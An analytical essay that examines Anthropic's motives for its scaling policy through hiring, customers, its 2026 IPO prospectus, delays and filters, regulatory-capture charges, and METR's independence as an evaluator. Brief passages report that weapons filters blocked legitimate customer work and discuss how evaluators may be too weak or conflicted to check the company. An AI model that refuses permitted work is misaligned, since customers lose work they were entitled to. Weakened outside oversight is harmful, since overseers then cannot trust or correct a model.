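Some prominent researchers did move from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August to concentrate on alignment, though he left Anthropic after about six months. OpenAI already had a scaling policy when both men resigned, but that evidently wasn't enough to keep Leike, who objected to how the company behaved.

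SignalFire, a venture capital firm, compiled broader figures from career profiles for its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025). It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Career profiles don't show why anyone stayed, and Anthropic's employees had good financial reasons to stay, because the company was growing fast and its shares were rising quickly in value. Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its recruits with a policy that was vaguer than Anthropic's and published eight months later.

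Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, which cites a Wall Street Journal interview. He resigned that September. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* quotes his warning that the leading companies are "gambling with our lives". He still thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but hard to protect when competitors were pushing ahead. A reputation for caution can therefore attract people who leave and publicly criticize the company when it disappoints them. Anthropic also had this reputation before it had a scaling policy. Well-known people in AI safety had been encouraging engineers to apply since soon after the company's founding in 2021.

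In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, one critic wrote that people had relied on it in making career decisions. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and in almost every such conversation had told him to hold Anthropic to it. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in these claims, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made plans because of it.

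His doubt about careers is fair, since the critic named nobody. But Habryka's account is first-hand evidence about what employees told outsiders. If employees were assuring them that the policy was binding, they were using it as a signal, whether or not it was written as one, and they thought it would be harder to abandon than it turned out to be.

Karnofsky also thought that if Anthropic paused alone, its rivals would probably find it easier to recruit and raise money. If he is right, a company benefits more from promising to stop than from stopping, as one would expect of a promise that requires little sacrifice until the company has to keep it.

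### What customers pay for

According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune magazine that Anthropic's aim of building safe AI led to its commercial success, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. This is plausible, but it concerns a different kind of safety from the one scaling policies address.

A bank that buys a chatbot for its customers needs one that won't invent account balances or leak personal data. The bank can test for the first problem and have an auditor look into the second. It can't easily check whether the model would help someone make a virus. It also gains little by choosing the safer supplier, since an epidemic would hurt the bank just as badly if the attacker had used another company's model.

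Surveys tend to blur the distinction between data security and catastrophic risk. Menlo Ventures questioned 600 American IT decision-makers for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024). Among organisations moving to a new model, 46% mentioned security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. Someone worried about stolen customer records would have given the same answer as someone worried about bioweapons, and the first worry is surely more common among people who buy software. Menlo had also invested in Anthropic, so it had an interest in showing that safety was a selling point.

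Anthropic's own account of how it wins business has little to do with its scaling policy. In its IPO prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, the company told investors that people try Claude for themselves and then press for it at work, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* adds that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue. Customers who mostly buy the newest models are paying for what those models can do.

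Customers also don't seem to have minded much when Anthropic weakened its scaling policy. It withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, and its revenue then grew by 145% in the second quarter. Growth slowed to 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz mentions several likely reasons for the slowdown, including some that customers can notice, such as the Fable model's retention of their data, the unpopularity of some of Anthropic's other models, and a strong new model from OpenAI.

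Safeguards against catastrophe can even annoy customers. Karnofsky said Anthropic's weapons filters created several tasks, including responding to complaints when the filters blocked legitimate work and deciding which customers to exempt. A scaling policy may still reassure a corporate lawyer who wants evidence that a supplier has thought about disasters, but OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's policy would probably be just as reassuring.

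### What Anthropic told investors

Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic on 25 September 2023, six days after Anthropic published its scaling policy. A deal of that size takes longer than six days to negotiate, so the published text can't have prompted it. Amazon may have known the policy was coming, or Anthropic may have wanted to publish it before the announcement, but the dates alone don't show either.

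The 2026 prospectus is better evidence, because a company can be sued for misleading the people who buy its shares. That liability also encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the filing was 335 pages long, and quoted Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" was very unusual. But leaving it out would have exposed the company to more legal trouble than including it, so the warning is weak evidence of conscience.

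The filing's passages about money are more useful. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft that Reuters saw a month before the filing became public. In the draft, Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear and said safety work was "resource-intensive" and competed with computing power and salaries for limited funds. In the published version, Yeni Safak reports, Anthropic also acknowledged that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" without similar constraints.

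Anthropic also warned that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's further warning that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could lead to a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". After Bhopal, careful chemical companies similarly suffered for another company's carelessness. An investor who takes this risk seriously would want both Anthropic and its competitors to be careful.

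The most hopeful statement in the draft was that Anthropic believed "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI systems, which are mostly qualities that customers can check. Anthropic didn't disclose in the draft how much it spent on safety research, as one would expect it to if it thought the spending would impress investors. Earlier that month, it had said that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing power in one sample week in July.

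Mowshowitz, who read the published prospectus closely, thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his view, the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. If he is right, Anthropic's management expected investors to like the mission but object to the sacrifices it might require.

Anthropic's voting arrangements also suggest that caution may not win over investors, since a company whose investors prized caution would have less need to protect it from them. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) found the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times in the prospectus, and noted that members of the public who buy shares will have no say in how the company is run. A single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines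 to watch* (2026) explained that Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI. But founders of other technology companies have kept control without aiming to protect caution, so Anthropic's founders may simply have wanted to stay in charge.

Critics have pointed out that investors valued Anthropic more highly as its policy became weaker. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* gives a valuation of around $4 billion when the company first promised to pause, $380 billion in the month it withdrew the promise, and $965 billion three months later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, in the newsletter itbb, reports that SaferAI, which grades AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later.

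Tech Trenches doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change in policy, and the figures wouldn't support that claim. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Growth that fast would hide any discount investors applied for a weaker policy, unless the discount was enormous.

### Did rivals follow Anthropic?

Only OpenAI published a policy within a few months of Anthropic's, although Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that "the other companies all followed suit" in that time. The others took much longer and published theirs around international summits, so they may have been responding to governments rather than to Anthropic.

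OpenAI is the most likely case of imitation, because it had no summit deadline to meet. Filters against weapons questions may be another, since Anthropic says some companies have adopted filters similar to its own, and no summit had set a deadline for those. But a rival whose tests gave the same worrying results might have developed similar filters independently.

Karnofsky once expected companies to compete over the text of their policies, and the text to improve their behaviour. He is now less optimistic about that. He thinks a company with committed employees does something useful in the spirit of its policy, and other companies then match what they can see. On this view, a company's staff matter more than its policy's wording, so hiring is more important to the race to the top than publishing.

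Anthropic wanted its rivals to copy its policy, which is hard to reconcile with a purely competitive motive. In the example above, a policy helps a careful company most when its careless rival doesn't have one. A company that mainly wanted to stand out to recruits and customers would have wanted its rivals not to publish anything similar. Anthropic urged all of them to publish policies, and later supported a law that required them to. It did keep the credit for going first, and a requirement to publish a policy is easiest to meet for a company that already has one. But on balance, its conduct suggests that it wanted more from the policy than an edge in hiring and sales.

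Competitive pressure, which was supposed to raise standards, can also lead a company to lower them. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Tech Trenches.

### Delays, filters and pauses

Companies have sometimes given up time or money for safety, with or without a scaling policy that told them to.

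| Act | Main cost | Did a scaling policy require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | About six months' delay, and probably billions of dollars | No, it had none |
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Computing power, staff time and blocked questions | Yes, because Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold |
| US government stops the launch of Anthropic's Fable, June 2026 | Delay | No |
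| OpenAI pauses some of its training, August 2026 | Delay | Partly, since it had promised to halt at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards |
| Anthropic puts off training its next model, November 2026 | Six weeks | No |

Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Amodei decided to keep testing the model rather than release it, partly because he didn't want to set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* said the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and reported that many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company would put safety before money. (The magazine's owner runs Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic.) Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay had "real commercial consequences" but had set the company's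 culture.

Imbrie and colleagues also treated the delay as a costly signal, and contrasted it with the rush that ChatGPT had set off. Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so the comparison reflected badly on her own company.

Anthropic's six-month delay in releasing a model is a good signal because, unlike a policy, it can't be revised later. But few people in 2022 foresaw how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic lost much more than it knew it was giving up. The delay also came a year before the scaling policy, so when Anthropic promised to stop if its models became too dangerous, people had a reason to believe it that they wouldn't have had with most companies. The policy may have drawn more credibility from Anthropic's reputation than it added to that reputation.

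The protections for Opus 4 cost much less. Anthropic called the expense reasonable, and Amodei had predicted a few months earlier that the company could block a very narrow range of dangerous tasks without making its models less commercially viable. The protections are a modest signal to outsiders and better evidence of what the policy did inside the company.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its filters so hard to bypass without something much like the scaling policy, because many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. He isn't sure the result justified the effort. It would have been strange for Anthropic to reorganise the work of so many engineers for a policy written purely to impress recruits and investors.

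The delay to Fable is not evidence about Anthropic's character, because the government imposed it. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is probably the closest any scaling policy has come to halting a company's work, though after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI might well have paused even without a policy.

Anthropic says its November delay had no such trigger. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down on its own. Five weeks later, it slowed down slightly. A six-week delay could be expensive for a company that depends so heavily on its newest models. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic clearly had the best model on the market in late October, and a leader can wait more easily than a company trying to catch up.

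Anthropic's announcement that it would delay a model was probably not aimed at investors. The New Republic reported that the company planned to sell its shares on 16 November. If it kept to that date, it had raised the money two weeks before the announcement. The delay also had no obvious benefit for customers.

Employees were more likely to care. Coxon had resigned in September, and Wang and Soni report that Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%. Keeping researchers like him may well be worth a six-week wait to a company with about 5,300 staff and $35 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic's leaders may also share some of his fear, in which case they didn't need a commercial reason to wait.

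## Do the charges of regulatory capture hold up?

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture can mean two opposite things. Some mean that the companies use voluntary policies, lobbying and friendly experts to keep regulation weak or absent. Others mean that the companies exaggerate the danger of AI to obtain strict rules that would protect them from competition by small firms and open models, whose weights anyone can download. Scaling policies could serve either purpose, because a document about engineered pandemics may reassure some legislators and frighten others.

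### Weak rules or a moat

The two charges predict opposite lobbying. A company that wants weak rules will oppose bills, ask for exemptions and point to its own good conduct, while one that wants protection from competitors will ask for licences and expensive duties and resist any exemption for small firms. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits the first charge. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 could fit the second, if the law burdens smaller rivals.

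A company could want a law that both leaves its models unrestricted and burdens its rivals. Suppose a law requires every developer to publish a safety framework, report to the state and hire an outside evaluator, but doesn't say how safe a model must be. A company with a scaling policy already does most of this, so complying would cost it only another $1 million a year, while a rival without a policy would pay $5 million.

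*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a former congressional staffer who said that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they needn't invest much more in compliance but their competitors have to meet the same standard.

### Seventeen interviews

That staffer took part in one of 17 interviews that Wei conducted in January and February 2024. The others were with academics, a serving congressional staffer, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. Wei did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. He showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

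| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting a company's own standards as the starting point for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials' admiration for technology executives |
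| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |

Most of the experts feared that the companies' influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three interviews discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and in two of those the expert doubted it was happening. One said that AI companies weren't seeking protection from competitors because they had yet to sell their products successfully. That is no longer true, since Anthropic alone took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The other said that talk of regulatory barriers made no sense when a training run cost a billion dollars. This argument holds up better, because $5 million in compliance costs would add only 0.5% to the cost of such a run.

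Wei and colleagues gave Anthropic's scaling policy and the 2023 White House commitments as examples of agenda-setting. One expert worried that such announcements largely set the agenda for regulation. Another observed that companies share selected examples of responsible conduct, either to show that regulation is less necessary or to influence officials' ideas of good practice. These are the motives of forestalling and shaping regulation, as described by someone outside the companies. But Wei and colleagues added that agenda-setting isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

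The interviews show what well-placed observers believed and are good evidence of how officials experienced the companies' influence. They can't show why Anthropic wrote its policy, because none of the experts spoke for the company. The list Wei showed the experts may also have prompted some answers, and the number of interviews in which a channel came up doesn't measure how well the channel worked.

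Wei and colleagues also set a demanding test for capture, which requires both that industry influenced policymakers and that the resulting policy harms the public interest. Most of the experts didn't think American AI policy had met this test. The test is hard to apply in any case, because the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and a rule that serves one may neglect another.

### A hundred news articles

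Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched news reports for capture. They listed 27 mechanisms in five groups, including lobbying, bribery, retaliation against whistleblowers and hyping technology. Two researchers read each of 100 articles and marked the mechanisms they found. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The researchers counted 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

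These counts depend heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. The counts also depend on who read the articles. Before the two researchers discussed their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but this didn't make the categories any clearer.

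Birhane and colleagues count an instance of lobbying whether or not it changed a law, so most of what they count is influence rather than capture by the standard of Wei and colleagues. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list is most useful as a guide to what an investigator might look for.

The researchers also sorted the arguments that people used to justify these activities into 11 types. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. None was that AI is too dangerous for small firms to build. One would expect this if companies mostly wanted weak rules, but the researchers were looking for arguments that excuse corporate power and may have been less alert to arguments for regulation.

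Birhane and colleagues don't mention scaling policies by name. The closest item on their list is "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without doing anything meaningful about it. People disagree about whether a scaling policy fits that description. Anthropic's filters against weapons questions are meaningful action, but its withdrawn promise to pause gives critics a reason to use the label. The researchers also recorded self-regulation as an argument against binding rules, but it was one of the less common arguments.

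### Bootleggers and Baptists

The charge that companies use regulation as a moat against competitors is much older than the AI industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance through licences that keep newcomers out. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described the alliances behind such rules. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. A politician could repeat the Baptists' arguments and please both groups.

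Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied this story to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. That October, the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, of lobbying that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

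Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said. He thought governments should start discussing the risks of much more capable systems before anyone had built them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Hinton's reply is stronger because he no longer had an AI company to protect. It shows that the fear wasn't a corporate invention, but companies could still exploit it, just as the bootleggers in Yandle's story benefited from the Baptists' sincere campaign.

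The dispute resumed in October 2025, after Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of what AI might become. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Clark said he found the attack perplexing. Amodei replied that Anthropic had many start-up customers and no reason to harm them, and that SB 53 exempted smaller companies from its main duties.

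All of these critics had commercial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that new rules might burden, and Ng runs a fund that creates AI companies. Meta, LeCun's employer, was giving away its models' weights, and Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government. Wei and colleagues questioned whether companies are sincere when they make accusations of capture that seem to serve their own interests, and cited Andreessen and LeCun among their examples. One of their experts also noted that Andreessen Horowitz had promised in 2023 to fund candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". The firm was therefore accusing others of seeking rules that would protect them from competition while itself seeking weak rules, which is another alleged form of capture. But a competitor may well be the first to notice that a rule favours someone else, so these interests are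 a reason to check the accusation rather than dismiss it.

Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate committee in May 2023 is the strongest evidence for the accusation, because he suggested that the government license the most capable models. But if OpenAI wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, it should have welcomed California's SB 1047. It opposed the bill, even though the bill required no licences.

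*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but it describes the technology industry in recent decades as "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats." It adds in a note that large firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage.

The companies' test reports also fit poorly with the charge of exaggeration. Anthropic admitted that its results on biological weapons were too ambiguous to persuade governments to act, and Karnofsky felt pressure to conclude that models fell short of the danger thresholds. A company that wanted to frighten legislators would have announced that its models had crossed one threshold after another. Executives may still exaggerate in speeches, but the documents at the centre of the dispute contain little exaggeration.

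Companies can also gain influence without exaggerating the dangers of AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who know they lack expertise will ask the dominant companies for it, and those companies have their own interests. A scaling policy makes this easier because it shows officials which company has already thought about the problem. The companies' advice is therefore a concern even if every danger they describe is real.

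### Can smaller rivals afford the rules?

The economic argument behind the moat charge is that a fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for smaller companies. If complying with a law costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion and half of revenue for one that brings in $10 million. The larger company could sincerely call the law a light burden even if compliance put the smaller one out of business.

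The example works only if the law applies to both companies, and the main American laws and proposals have avoided that.

| Law or proposal | Computing power used in training | Financial test | Would it cover a company with $10 million in revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training cost above $100 million | Only if it could pay for such a training run |
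| EU AI Act, strictest rules for general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | None | Yes, if it trained a large enough model |
| SB 53, law 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Only by the lighter duties, if it trained such a model |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ operations | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research budget above $1 billion | Only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research |

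Spending $5 million to comply with SB 53 would take 1% of the revenue of a company that had just reached the law's $500 million threshold. That is about 70 times the share Anthropic would spend with annual revenue of $35 billion, so the larger company still has an advantage. But $5 million is very unlikely to drive a company out of a business in which a single training run can cost many times that. Anthropic was well below the threshold when it published its first scaling policy in 2023, so a law like SB 53 would have exempted it from the heaviest duties at the time.

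These thresholds are evidence against the idea that Anthropic wanted to drive out small competitors. A company with that aim would have asked for the revenue test to be removed, or at least kept quiet about it, but Anthropic included a similar test in its own proposal. The exemption even weakens safety, because a new company with little revenue but a lot of investors' money could train a dangerous model without being covered. Anthropic's research-budget test would cover the richest of these companies.

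The argument is stronger in Europe, because the EU's computing threshold ignores revenue. Two of Wei's experts mentioned Mistral, a French start-up, unprompted. Cédric O, a former French official who was by then a co-founder of Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the AI Act. A rule that large companies can afford to follow may therefore hurt a small firm, but a small firm can also lobby for weak rules for itself.

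A size threshold is less effective at protecting developers of open models. As Meta argued in opposing SB 1047, a developer that publishes its weights can't control what others do with them. A law that required reliable safeguards against questions about weapons would therefore be much harder for an open developer to meet, whether it was Meta or a start-up. SB 53 doesn't require this, because each developer writes its own framework. Anthropic's June 2026 framework might, since it would let a government agency seek a ban on releasing models if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe.

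Such a ban would favour Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which sell access to models they control. It also has an obvious safety reason, because nobody can recall a published model. The ban would affect competitors the same way whether a company supported it out of concern for safety or out of self-interest, so that effect isn't evidence of motive. Support for rules that burdened open models without making anyone safer, such as a duty to register harmless ones, would be better evidence of self-interest. None of the laws and proposals in the table contains such a rule.

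### METR and Anthropic's investors

In September 2026 the moat charge spread from the companies to METR. Amodei had just promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and named METR as an example. Two days later Bass (2026), a Substack writer, claimed on X that Anthropic had built "a regulatory capture machine" and called for a congressional investigation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the post drew nearly five million views, but Protos had not checked whether the post was true.

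Bass based his claim on the investments of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved shares in Anthropic to a charitable organisation in early 2025, and by that November Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million. Forbes later estimated it at no more than 0.8% of the company, or up to about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. According to Bass, this wealth supports the organisations that fund METR, as well as journalists who write about the dangers of AI. He concluded that METR couldn't risk harming Anthropic.

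Moskovitz replied that his foundation held all the shares and that he did not personally benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation that Bass had included in the chain, said the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient Giving. Neither reply fully answers Bass, since a foundation can have more to give away when its shares rise, and grant recipients may know this. But Bass also made the much stronger claim that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll", which contradicts METR's own account of its funding.

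METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by their employees or at their direction. It earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Its list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. The list doesn't name Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, or Coefficient Giving, but it is incomplete and includes funds that pool money from many donors. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported that METR had raised $71 million in six months, and that some of its main funders had links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk among other causes.

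The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR lists as a supporter, has a clearer link to Anthropic than anything in Bass's post. The fund recommends grants that come largely from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Tallinn has also given money for years to people who want much stricter limits on AI, so his grants don't necessarily make METR lenient toward Anthropic. Still, a strict auditor would at least want to disclose the connection.

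Bass says that METR must protect Anthropic's share price, and also that METR gains when people become more afraid of AI. He could therefore explain a METR report that Claude is dangerous as fearmongering and a report that it is safe as favouritism, so neither report would test his theory.

METR's published work gives some reason to doubt the accusation of favouritism. *METR's Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's argument that its models carried very little risk of automating research. METR pointed out that the models had become too capable for most of Anthropic's tests, so the argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 Anthropic employees. An evaluator protecting the company would have had little reason to draw attention to this. METR (2026) also published both the original and updated reviews and explained how they differed.

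### Friends, access and permission

The financial argument may be the weakest part of the case against METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, relied more on personal ties and quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked from a shared research centre that housed some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally not be allowed to audit it, and Gyges thought that under a similar rule METR itself would probably have to stand aside.

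Gyges also argued that METR had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take back any authority it had granted. Later arrangements partly confirm this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people from METR were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic could require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they published. Six people can learn a good deal about a company with about 5,300 staff, but they can't watch all of it. METR also uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it studies, so a company that disliked a report could make METR's work much harder by withdrawing that access, even if it had never paid METR.

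According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. By its own account, METR meets the financial part of this standard, but an evaluator that needs the company's models, offices and permission depends on it operationally to some degree. The difficulty with Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic has also hired as an evaluator, is financial. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, though Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

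Some of METR's independence may also become harder to preserve as Anthropic's employees grow rich. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of what happens when their donations become the main source of money for the organisations meant to oversee the company. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. METR has a rule against accepting donations from current employees of AI companies, but other groups that study or criticise Anthropic may not. An organisation could also hesitate to offend a likely future donor, even if nobody had promised it anything.

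These concerns are mostly about whether METR can check Anthropic now. They are much weaker evidence about why Anthropic adopted a scaling policy in 2023, when Moskovitz's shares were worth far less and no METR employees had desks at the company. Karnofsky is the more important connection for that period. He was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, while he helped METR develop and pitch the idea of scaling policies, which Anthropic was the first to adopt.

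That is a conflict of interest, and it makes METR's support for Anthropic's first policy weaker evidence of the policy's quality. But Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the design, had worked at OpenAI. METR also set strict conditions for carrying on because of a dangerous rival, which gave Anthropic little leeway.
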